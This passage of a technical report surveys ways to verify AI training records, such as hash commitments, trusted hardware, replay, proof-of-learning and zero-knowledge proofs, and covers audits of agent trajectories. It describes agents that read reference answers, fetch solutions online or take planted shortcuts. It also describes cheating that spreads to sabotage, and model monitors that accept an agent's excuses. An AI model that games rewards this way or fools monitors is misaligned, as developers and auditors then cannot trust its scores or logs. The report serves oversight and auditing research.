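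Selective disclosure doesn't work well for searches. If the auditor asked for every episode with a hot oven, the company could show only 1,200 of the 2,000, and each proof would still be valid. To check for omissions, the auditor would need access to all one million records, perhaps on the company's premises, and could recalculate the root to confirm that none was missing from the committed set.

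A company can also delete content without breaking its commitment. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers a hash of each entry's content rather than the content itself, so it still verifies after the operator erases the content of old entries but leaves the entries in the chain. The robot company could likewise delete its videos and keep their hashes, but then nobody could find out what the videos had shown unless exact replay works.

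### Logs for training runs and agents

Several recent systems apply these methods to AI. *Atlas* (2025) collects signed descriptions of datasets, weights and settings in an append-only Merkle tree. It can also include the root from one stage of development in the tree for the next. For the robot, this would mean including the root of the world model's training records, so that later changes to those records would also be detectable. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) keeps a hash chain of an agent's actions and periodically records a commitment on a blockchain.

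In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the training platform hashes and signs the files while the job runs, which is an advantage if someone other than the developer owns the platform. The current version handles only classification and regression on tables and images, not reinforcement learning in generated environments.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) log every training update in a signed chain, with hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. In their main tests, on language models of up to two billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19%. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a simpler ledger that lists the documents used in each step, but states that checking the ledger doesn't verify that the training ran correctly.

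### Three dishonest developers

A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the record was true, that the developer left nothing out, or that training used the episodes. The table applies this to three versions of the robot company.

| Developer | What it does | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the log | In September, changes "rubric 4" to "rubric 3" in the April records | No |
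| Logs falsely from the start | Uses rubric 4 in April, but its software records "rubric 3" | Yes |
| Runs an unlogged job | After the logged run, trains the robot on 50,000 more kitchens with hurried instructions | Yes |

If a developer edits its log, an auditor will detect the change on opening any of the altered records. The mismatch doesn't show whether the change was deliberate, so the developer could blame a damaged disk, but it couldn't hide that the original record was gone.

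A developer that logs false records can still pass every hash check. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software write 28 false records, and its hash chain still verified on all of them. Committing to records early does make lying harder, because the developer has to invent the details before it knows what investigators will ask. If an auditor reran the judge with rubric 3 and got 96 for an episode with a logged score of 88, the developer couldn't then change the logged score.

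Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that examining the log alone cannot rule out an unlogged job. If two companies have identical logs but one also ran a secret job, any test that reads only the logs must give the same answer for both, so it can't confirm that either log is complete. Adding signatures or depositing the roots with an outsider doesn't help, because the secret job changes neither.

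Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping a second record, written by somebody the developer doesn't control, and checking each record against the other. If the robot company rented its world model, the provider's records could serve as the second record. For example, a bill for 1,050,000 episodes would not match a log of one million. A company that runs its own world model has no such outside record.

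### Hardware that signs the log

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering its contents through software. The hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's chips extend this protection to GPUs and the connections between them.

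*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system from the company EQTY that uses such hardware to log training. Keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs any data or code loaded later. If the robot company ran its judge this way, it couldn't load rubric 4 and have the hardware sign a record of loading rubric 3.

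The signature identifies the software but doesn't show that it is correct. An auditor has to read the logging program and check that its hash matches the signed one. Otherwise, the hardware could be signing the output of a program that writes "rubric 3" every time. The developer also physically possesses the chips, and in 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its protection could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

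Many older GPUs lack this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) works around this by keeping the model's state and the record-keeping in a protected processor, while an ordinary GPU does most of the calculation. The processor checks the GPU's work by repeating a random sample of it.

Signed logs would make it much harder for a developer to log false information, but they don't cover jobs run on machines outside the system.

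### Comparing the log with the computers

An auditor can look for a hidden job by comparing the total computing in the log with what the company's chips could have done. Suppose the robot company had 200 accelerators from January to June, which could supply about 869,000 accelerator-hours. Generating the million episodes, at eight accelerators per world, used 267,000 of those. If judging and training used another 420,000, about 182,000 remain for tests, crashes and idle time.

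The remaining hours are too few for a second run of the same size, but they are enough for the 50,000 hidden kitchens, which would take only about 30,000 hours to generate and train on. This method therefore works best against large jobs, but a fairly small one might be enough to teach a robot to hurry.

The compute totals are also uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations might have used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A dishonest developer could attribute a hidden job's computing to these repeated calculations.

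Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking the totals with power meters and devices that intercept data between chips. Their proposals are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Inspectors would also have to establish that the developer had no chips elsewhere. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many employees know about the hidden job and how loyal those employees are.

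For the robot, an easier test is to compare the hash of the released weights with that of the last logged checkpoint. A mismatch would expose the training on extra kitchens, which changed the weights after the log ended. But the developer could delay the last log entry and record the altered weights as checkpoint 5,000. The hashes would then match, and an auditor would need proof that the logged episodes had produced those weights.

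## Proving which experience trained a model

An auditor can repeat part of the training to check whether the logged episodes produced the household robot's weights. The auditor loads checkpoint 3,113, applies update 3,114 using the 256 episodes in the log, and compares the result with the logged checkpoint 3,114. If the company trained on other episodes, the two sets of weights should differ. But rounding can make them differ slightly even when the log is accurate, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference to accept.

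### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it, and the organiser of a shared training run to be able to trust other people's computers. During training, the developer saves:

- a checkpoint after every *k* updates
- the list of training examples in each update, in order
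- hashes of those examples
- the settings, such as the size of each update.

The verifier then does the following:

1. *Check the starting point.* If the developer claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If training started from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
2. *Find the largest changes.* The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the *Q* largest moves in each epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
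3. *Repeat them.* For each move, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, reruns the *k* updates, and compares the result W′ with the saved checkpoint W.

The verifier accepts the record if every comparison satisfies

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues check the largest moves because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who skips work is likely to leave a jump.

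The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest rerun and smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. In a test with a small image classifier, rerunning one update at a time gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Rerunning all 78,000 updates from the start gave an error of 96%, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training.

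Shorter stretches between checkpoints require more storage. Suppose the robot's policy has three billion weights. An exact restart also requires the optimizer's running averages, which bring a checkpoint to about 36 GB. Saving a checkpoint after each of the 5,000 updates would take 180 TB, which would cost about $12,000 to keep in archive storage for five years. Saving one after every hundredth update would cost about $120, but checking a single update could then require rerunning up to 100.

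The verifier must repeat *Q* × *k* updates per epoch, where *Q* is the number of intervals between checkpoints that it checks and *k* is the number of updates in each interval. If the developer saves one checkpoint per epoch, as many already do, checking one interval per epoch requires repeating the entire run. With ten checkpoints per epoch, it requires repeating a tenth of the run.

The household robot first learned from video games, so its record would have to include that training too. The company couldn't pass off the pretrained weights as random, because the statistical test is sensitive. In the image classifier, the test detected training after seven updates on average.

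### Why a forged record can pass

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof would take at least as much computing as honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that Zhang and colleagues, and later Fang and colleagues, found ways to make false proofs with little computing. Fang and colleagues' paper, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), explains that the tolerance has no firm basis, because proving which deviations are harmless depends on unsolved problems in learning theory.

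If the tolerance for each update is 0.1% of the distance between two unrelated models, the permitted deviations over 5,000 updates could add up to roughly five times that distance. A dishonest developer could choose every deviation to push the weights the same way, whereas genuine rounding errors point in no particular direction.

*OVIG* keeps a tolerance but measures it more carefully, by running the same training honestly on different GPUs and recording how much the gradients differ. A gradient is the change that an update calculates for each weight, before later steps such as clipping can shrink it. The verifier also looks at the whole range of differences, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights.

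In tests on language, image and diffusion models, an attacker who knew OVIG's limits and stayed within them never produced the targeted behaviour. The same kind of attack succeeded against proof-of-learning and two other earlier methods in at least one setting each. OVIG increased the computation needed for training by 14.3%.

This is good evidence that a better tolerance helps, but the limit still comes from experiments, so a new attack might stay within it. OVIG also doesn't cover tampering with the optimizer's stored state, and it assumes most auditors are honest.

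### Choosing which updates to rerun

If developers know which updates an auditor will check, they can cheat on the others. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, therefore have the developer commit to the complete record first. Only then does a public source of random numbers determine which updates the auditor reruns. If *b* of *N* updates are false and the auditor picks *s* at random, the chance of picking at least one false update is approximately

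1 − (1 − b/N)<sup>s</sup>

The dishonest developer who secretly trained the robot on 50,000 extra kitchens would have needed about 195 extra updates. If the developer spread their effect over 195 of the 5,000 logged updates, an auditor who reran 100 at random would have a 98% chance of picking at least one of them. If the developer hid the entire change in the last logged update, the chance would be only 2%, but that update would be far larger than those around it, so an auditor who also checked the largest moves should find it. Using both methods makes the extra training much harder to hide, provided the tolerance is too small to cover the false updates.

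Unusual updates help auditors find only some kinds of cheating. In *ReplayAudit*, a group of updates with unusual statistics contained 9 of 15 updates with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 that the developer had skipped. Concentrating on this group shortened the audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but lengthened it by 38% in a test where the group contained none of the skipped updates.

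The researchers also repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched bit for bit. An auditor who can use the same hardware and deterministic software may therefore not need a tolerance.

### Exact replay on different hardware

An outside auditor often has different chips, which can give slightly different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes these differences by calculating with extra digits and then rounding. Rounding alone isn't enough, because if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3. When a number is close to such a boundary, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. This gave identical training results on three types of Nvidia GPU, but the largest model had only 117 million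 parameters.

The method is "optimistic" because people accept the training unless an auditor challenges it. *Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, uses a similar arrangement in which several trainers run the same job. If their results differ, a referee looks for the first point of disagreement. The trainers compare checkpoint 2,500, then 1,250 or 3,750, halving the range each time. For the robot's 5,000 updates, this takes at most 13 comparisons. The referee then repeats only the disputed calculation.

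The referee needs at least one honest trainer. *Verde* acknowledges that trainers might collude, or share a fault because they use the same data centre. The robot company would also have to pay for the training at least twice, which it is unlikely to do for an auditor's benefit.

Verde relies on RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every chip and rounds them at the same points. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so splitting the work differently doesn't change the sequence. The same approach would help reproduce a world model's starting noise.

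In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a 1.6-billion-parameter language model. They published its training data, its code, and a checkpoint from every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check that every bit matches. Repeating the whole run would be too expensive for any one person, so the plan is for volunteers to check different steps. Making the training reproducible slows the core operations to several times their usual running time.

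The robot company could adopt the calculations without publishing its data, but then only auditors with access to the data could check them. OPEN-1B was trained on a fixed stream of text, which a seed and a list of documents fully determine. The company would need more than these because the robot's episodes depend on what it had already learned.

### Traces that training data leave behind

An auditor can also look for signs of the training data in the model itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *proof of training data* as any method of showing which data produced a set of weights. The paper's method has the developer commit to a random seed in advance, so the developer can't choose convenient random numbers later. It then tests for temporary overfitting, which means that models do unusually well on examples they have just seen.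 If checkpoint 3,114 showed no such improvement on the episodes that update 3,114 supposedly used, the auditor would have reason to doubt the log.

Choi and colleagues caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. But the overfitting test can show only that a model trained on the listed data, not that it trained on nothing else. Liu and Sharma found that the test couldn't reliably detect added data, such as the 50,000 kitchens the developer hid.

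Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, checks its signed log by rerunning a random 1% of updates. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, it detected added, removed and replaced data almost every time when the amount was large enough to affect the model's behaviour. However, the practical version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's computer. They assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program, but a determined developer might find a way to do so.

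### Zero-knowledge proofs

Rerunning an update gives the auditor access to the weights and episodes. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing its private data. The developer commits to the weights and data, writes the calculation as a large set of equations, and proves that its private numbers satisfy all of them. Multiplying matrices involves very long sums, which the verifier checks in rounds that a false total would almost certainly fail. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the problem halves in size, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

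According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), at least one equation in such a proof would fail if the developer replaced an example, skipped an update or changed a setting. This is a much stronger guarantee than a tolerance on distances.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. Training is harder to prove than a single use of a model because it takes longer, keeps changing the model's state, and often involves randomness, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *zkDL* (2023) presented an early system for neural networks, and Kaizen followed with a way to combine proofs of many updates. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached models with 13 billion parameters by proving LoRA fine-tuning, a less compute-intensive kind of training that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

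In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. The method doesn't use the training history, so it could prove that the released weights make the robot reach into hot ovens, but not which episodes caused this.

The table combines figures from these papers and a review, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The tests used different hardware and settings, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

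| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every calculation in an update | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes per update |
| *zkLoRA* | A LoRA update | 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes per update, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A LoRA update | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds per update on two to four GPUs |
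| *zkLLMPoT* | A finished model's test results | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

Verification is quick. Liao and colleagues' proofs took less than four seconds to check, so the developer bears almost all of the cost.

Proving the household robot's training this way would take an enormous amount of computation. Liao and colleagues' updates each used one text example, and the fastest took 122 seconds to prove. The robot's training had 5,000 updates, each using 256 episodes. If each episode took as long to prove as one text example, proving them all would take about 43,000 GPU-hours. If each of an episode's 2,880 actions took that long, the total would be about 125 million GPU-hours. Both estimates are based on LoRA updates, and proving updates to all of the robot's weights would probably take longer.

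Zero-knowledge proofs could be more useful for questions about the data. ZkAudit lets a developer commit to its training data and later prove the answer to an auditor's question. If an auditor asked how many prompts contain the word "oven", the developer couldn't leave out 800 of them, as it could if it chose which records to show. The developer would still have to disclose its training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof's public instructions essentially contain the method, which is often a trade secret.

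### What reinforcement learning adds

All of these methods check whether training used certain data correctly. In reinforcement learning, the developer could also lie about where the data came from. Suppose the robot company used an old world model that took less compute to run in April but logged the episodes as version 3's. A rerun of update 3,114 would still match perfectly, because the update did use those episodes.

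The verifier therefore has to check three links for each episode:

- *The world link:* the named world model produced these frames from the recorded prompt, seed and actions.
- *The acting link:* the named checkpoint chose these actions after receiving these frames.
- *The update link:* the named update changed the weights using these episodes and their scores.

With both frames and actions on record, the verifier can check the first two links separately by giving the recorded actions to the world model and the recorded frames to the robot's policy.

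The acting link can fail without any dishonesty. Producing episodes takes most of the time in reinforcement learning for language models, so developers look for ways to speed it up. *What Broke &amp; Why* warns that some of these methods change the probabilities of the model's actions. If the company ran a compressed copy of checkpoint 3,110, the record should name the copy, because the original might have acted differently. If several checkpoints acted in one episode, as can happen in *RollVerify* (2026), the verifier has to check each segment against the checkpoint that produced it.

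The update link includes the scores, so an auditor also has to rerun the judge on the recorded video. Researchers have begun working on verifiable reward models (*VRMaaS*, 2026).

None of the training systems reviewed by Xia and colleagues specifically proves a reinforcement learning update. Extending them to do so seems possible in principle. Liang and colleagues point out that common methods of training language models on preferences change the formula for the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, but not the model's own calculations. The world link and the acting link would still need checking even if the update were proved.

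### Checking episodes from untrusted machines

The acting link has been the most useful in practice because some projects train on episodes generated on strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model that Prime Intellect trained this way. A contributor to such a project could save money by running a smaller model, or submit answers from an outdated checkpoint.

Prime Intellect checks the contributors with *TOPLOC* (2025). As a language model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. The contributor's software makes a compact fingerprint of some of them and sends it with the answer. A validator then runs the correct model over the finished text and compares its own activations with the fingerprint. The comparison allows for small differences caused by using a different GPU.

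Validation can be up to 100 times faster than generation because a model has to write an answer one token at a time but can process a finished answer all at once. Validators can save more time by checking only a random sample. Contributors don't know which answers the validators will check, and they lose their reward and face a penalty if one fails.

Matching activations show that the right model processed the text, but another model could have written it. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checks whether the chosen tokens fit the model's probabilities and whether the submitted data make sense.

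In tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the number format, with no false alarms. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so an episode of 50,000 tokens would need about 400 KB, which is twice as much as the text itself but still easy to store. A similar method, *grail Proof*, needs 4 bytes per token, about half as much. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes the use of grail Proof with 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and programming.

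These results make the acting link fairly easy to check for language models. They aren't cryptographic proofs, because both methods accept small differences, and a method that catches every known kind of cheating might still miss new ones. But cryptographic proofs are getting faster. The review by Xia and colleagues includes a commercial system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter language model at 53 tokens per second on one GPU.

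### What the robot company could prove today

The company could give an auditor good evidence for all three links by allowing reruns, but it couldn't prove the whole history without revealing its data.

| Link | Evidence from reruns | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| World | Strong if the company owns the world model and kept the original type of GPU | Existing large systems are for language models, not video |
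| Acting | Strong if the company kept the exact frames and the checkpoint | Practical for some language models, but not yet shown for a robot's policy |
| Update | Strong with deterministic software and the complete training state | Possible for small LoRA updates, far too expensive for this run |

The world link is the most vulnerable to numerical differences, because errors build up over an episode. If the company stored the world model's internal codes, the auditor can restart the model from them at each chunk of video and check many chunks at once.

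The auditor could check the world link by regenerating a random sample of episodes. If the company had logged 1% of its episodes under the wrong world model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Regenerating the sample would cost about $760 with eight B200s per world.

If the company rented its world model, the auditor couldn't rerun it without the provider's help. The provider could sign each video together with a hash of the model that made it, or run the model in protected hardware. Otherwise the auditor would have to take the provider's word for the world link, even if the company had documented everything else carefully.

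To check the acting link, the auditor would run checkpoint 3,110 on the recorded frames, calculate the probability of each recorded action, and compare it with the logged probability. The auditor could also check that the policy would have picked the recorded gripper movements, given the random seed for the robot's choices. A fingerprint like TOPLOC's might make this possible on other chips, but the company would first have to measure how much the policy's activations vary from chip to chip.

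The update link has the best evidence behind it, because researchers have exactly repeated fine-tuning steps and an entire reinforcement learning run on the same hardware. Checking every update that used a hot oven would still take a lot of computation. Only one episode in 500 contains a hot oven, but an update that uses 256 episodes has a 40% chance of including at least one, so the auditor would have to rerun about 2,000 of the 5,000 updates. Rerunning 100 of those, chosen at random, would give a 99% chance of catching a company that had falsified 5% of the 2,000.

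## What audits of experience logs have found

Even if the household-robot company can prove that its logged episodes produced the robot's weights, the log is worth keeping only if reading it helps someone repair the robot. The case for logging has four premises:

1. Flaws in environments shape the agents that train in them.
2. The flaws show in the agents' trajectories.
3. Someone can find them among millions of episodes.
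4. Finding them changes what developers do.

Most of the evidence comes from language models that write code or use software tools, because text logs are the easiest to search.

### Flaws that agents learn from

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) deliberately gave a small language model a flaw, using ten examples to train it to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". During reinforcement learning, a faulty reward gave bonus points to some of the answers that contained QZXBT. In three earlier runs with nearly the same settings, Nautiyal removed the answers that earned the bonus and retrained the model. The share of test prompts that produced QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference, so the faulty rewards had caused part of the behavior.

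Unintended flaws in an environment can affect how a model behaves outside it. *Avalon-M1* cites 2025 research by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learned to cheat in real coding environments also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging work.

An agent has to find a flaw in its environment before it can learn to exploit it, and current agents are good at finding flaws. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, and seven agents took them in 21% to 76% of runs. Adding a rule about valid solutions to the instructions reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 62% to 38% but made much less difference to the other six. The test measured how readily agents use a shortcut after they have finished training. An agent still in training would also receive a reward for using it.

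Flaws can also lower scores. If an environment crashes and returns a zero, the crash counts as the agent's failure during training. Suppose the robot company's software timed out and recorded a zero whenever the robot waited a minute for an oven to cool. The robot would learn not to wait, even though the rubric was sound.

### What the trajectories revealed in Avalon-M1

General Reasoning describes its audits in detail in *Avalon-M1*. The company trained a language model with 120 billion parameters to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments that included software projects, trading and scientific research. Most were task environments that ran on ordinary software, not worlds simulated by a neural network.

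The developers audited the environments before training and kept auditing them using the agents' sessions, which they call episodes. The table shows the most common kinds of flaw and how many environments needed at least one fix for each. An environment can be counted in several rows.

| Kind of flaw | Environments |
|---|---|
| The agent could see reference answers, scoring rubrics or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
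| Crashes or resource limits ended sessions | 49 |
| The environment graded repeat submissions again | 48 |
| The grading was wrong or the task was impossible | 34 |
| Input that should not have counted ended the episode | 24 |
| Agents working at the same time interfered with each other's files or grading | 24 |
| The environment blocked honest work or hid its results | 23 |
| One fixed answer earned much of the score | 16 |
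| A program passed its work to an existing tool instead of doing it | 15 |
| The agent could recover the solution from files, version history or the internet | 14 |

Many of these kinds of flaw were first found in the sessions, not in code reviews. This is good evidence that an experience log adds information even when the environment is a readable program. The most common flaw was also easy to see in the sessions, because the reference answers usually reached the agent through feedback, tool results or error messages, which are all part of a trajectory.

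Other flaws show only when someone compares many trajectories. In a cricket betting environment, the agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by the market's odds. The developers suspect that the model remembered the results of some matches from its original training.

### Why a trajectory may not be enough

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) argues that only a trajectory can show whether an agent cheated, because honest and dishonest solutions can earn the same score. *BenchShield* (2026) found that the trajectory alone wasn't enough either. In its test, a language model was given 40 trajectories, with their task descriptions and outcomes, and asked which ones involved cheating. It was right 36.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. With a majority vote over three answers per trajectory, it missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the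 honest runs.

The correct labels also drew on the grader's source code, the record of how the grader reached the score, and the task's configuration. The grader's code shows which of the attempts recorded in a trajectory could affect the score. The sample is small, and a stronger model might do better, but no reader can work out a scoring rule from a trajectory that doesn't contain it.

The same problem would arise with the household robot. If the world model drew a hot oven without a glow, a video of the robot taking out a tray would look harmless. The viewer would need the prompt to know that the rolls had just finished baking, and the rubric to know that the judge deducted points for pauses. This is a reason to store the learning record with the video.

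### Six meanings of "auditable"

A complete and accurate log can still be of little help in explaining what an agent learned. *Auditability Is Not One Property* divides auditability into six properties and tests each one separately. Its agents learned to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole) or to swing up a jointed arm (Acrobot).

| Property | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Do the hashes match, and do the recorded actions replay exactly? | Yes, for all 2.9 million steps replayed |
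| Lossless coding | Does the compressed log decode to the original? | Yes, but the files were 8% to 10% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | Do simple rules drawn from the log apply to new situations? | They covered 98% of decisions in CartPole and 96% in Acrobot |
| Behavioural agreement | Do agents with similar rules act alike? | Two CartPole agents agreed on 51.4% of new states |
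| Composition quality | Does a policy assembled from the rules perform well? | It scored 206 in CartPole, where four of the eight agents reached the maximum of 500 |
| Value-model reliability | Are estimates of future reward accurate? | No, in either task |

When the experimenter changed one reward in a copy of a CartPole log, the hash-checking program rejected the copy at the first step.

The agents chose the same action much less often than their rules suggested. To produce the rules, software divided each measurement, such as the pole's angle, into four ranges and recorded the action an agent usually took in each combination of ranges. Two agents both had rules for 77 of these combinations, and all 77 rules matched. But when the experimenter tested both agents on 10,000 new states, they chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. CartPole has two actions, and always predicting the more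 common one would have been right 51.3% of the time.

One possible reason is that the four ranges are too coarse, so two agents can share a rule and still differ in many of the states it covers. The tasks are also tiny, so the percentages may not apply to a household robot. The result still matters because the rules didn't predict whether two agents would act alike, even though the log they were drawn from passed every integrity check. Similarly, the robot company might correctly conclude from its log that the robot usually waited beside hot ovens in training, but it would still have to test the robot in new kitchens.

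### Finding a flaw among millions of episodes

General Reasoning's developers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Software first reduced each session to a record of its tool results, its errors and why it ended. It then ran four kinds of check, which the robot company could adapt as follows.

| Check | In *Avalon-M1* | For the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that must always hold | One final result per session; every reward a finite number | One final score per episode, between 0 and 100 |
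| Health rates | Sessions lost to software errors | Episodes that the world model or judge failed to finish |
| Signatures | Text that suggests an agent reached the grader's files or received a reference answer | Prompts that mention heat; a gripper inside an oven |
| Scores | Many sessions with exactly the same score; the three best sessions in each environment | The same, for each task type and world-model version |

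Checking scores can reveal a flaw that nobody predicted. In one environment, 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly the same score. A program that printed "error" for every input would earn that score, which was 75% of the best honest result. The developers also reconstructed the output of the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it did. Reaching straight into the oven saves the robot time, so some of the highest-scoring oven episodes would probably show this habit.

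The developers confirmed every finding against the raw logs before acting on it. They kept these off the computers the agents controlled, since an agent able to change almost any file could otherwise have altered the logs.

Signatures work less well for faults nobody has described, so several organisations have built tools that use language models to read the logs. The best known is Docent, from the AI research organisation Transluce. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Introducing Docent* how it looks for broken tasks, faults in the software around an agent, and unexpected behaviour. Users can ask questions in ordinary language or have Docent group similar trajectories, and Transluce reports that some users monitor reinforcement learning with it.

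Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents a newer feature that combines model reading with database searches. The searches are fast and always give the same result, so they can narrow down the log before a model reads any of it. The robot company could search for episodes that mention baking and scored above 80, then have a model check whether the gripper touched anything hot.

Reading logs can correct a wrong explanation for a low score. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on the coding test Terminal-Bench. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, an analysis with the log-reading tool Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. In *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the UK's AI Security Institute describes its own similar open-source tool and notes that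 logs can reveal bugs and refusals behind a low score.

Successful examples don't show how much these tools miss. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined the errors models made when reading trajectories. Some models accepted a trajectory because the user in it seemed satisfied or the agent sounded aware of what it was doing. Others detected the cheating but classified it as poor engineering. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* also reports that models often accept a sophisticated excuse from the agent whose log they are reading.

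False alarms are a separate problem. In the benchmark on coding environments, all the model readers wrongly flagged the same honest trajectory in only 3.5% of cases. That rate is good for a small collection, but in the robot's log it would produce about 35,000 false alarms. Even if the readers also found all 2,000 hot-oven episodes, people would have to watch more than 1,200 hours of video to separate those episodes from the false alarms.

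Hodoscope maps the actions of different groups of agents and highlights those that are more common in one group, which people can then examine and judge. The robot company could use it to compare episodes from before and after the second world-model update. Quick movements into ovens might then stand out, even if nobody had thought to search for them.

Combining methods seems to be the most reliable approach for now. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, contains 103 examples of models that tried to get around a task's constraints without being told to. METR found its natural examples through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of unusual scores. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model specifically to answer questions about other models, including whether they are cheating,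 but this is still a research plan.

### What developers did with the findings

General Reasoning's developers merged 305 fixes into the code of 114 environments. Government evaluators have acted on logs too. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AI tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests.

Environments often needed more than one repair. In a collection of programming tasks called OpenSWE, agents could find the solution in the project's version history. After the developers fixed this, an audit found that agents had fetched the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The developers then restricted network access.

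These repairs changed the environments while the model was still training in them. At first, a failed attempt in the environment SWE-rebench V2 returned the names of hidden tests, but later it returned only the result and some counts. The developers also changed the shared software that ran the environments and added newly published environments partway through. As with Echoverse's lodging site, a record of this run would need the version of each environment, not just its name, and the version of the shared software for every session.

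The versions could even help explain which environments the agents practised in. The training system chose environment *i* with a probability proportional to

exp(|g<sub>i</sub>| / 0.1)

g<sub>i</sub> ← 0.993 g<sub>i</sub> + 0.007 Δ<sub>i</sub>

where Δ is the latest change in the average score, measured in standard deviations and limited to between −6 and 6. The system ignores the sign of *g*, so an environment attracts more practice when its scores are falling as well as when they are rising. Suppose scores had been steady, with *g* at zero, and a repair stopped agents from cheating. The largest possible drop would change *g* to −0.042 and multiply the environment's weight by e<sup>0.42</sup>, or about 1.5. An investigator who didn't know about the repair might look for the cause in the agent.

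Fixing an environment also doesn't remove what the agent has already learned there. To measure how much the 305 fixes improved the model, the developers would have to train a second model without them. There is therefore strong evidence that logs lead developers to fix environments, but weaker evidence that the fixes improve the finished agent.

### Tracing a habit back to its episodes

*Data attribution* methods estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behaviour. A common one, TracIn, compares the direction in which training on an episode moved the weights with the direction that would make the behaviour more likely.

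Suppose the robot's policy had only two weights. Training on one episode raises the first by 0.3 and lowers the second by 0.1. If raising the first weight by 1 adds 2 points to the robot's tendency to reach into ovens, and raising the second by 1 adds 1 point, the episode's score is

0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5

The positive score suggests that the episode strengthened the habit.

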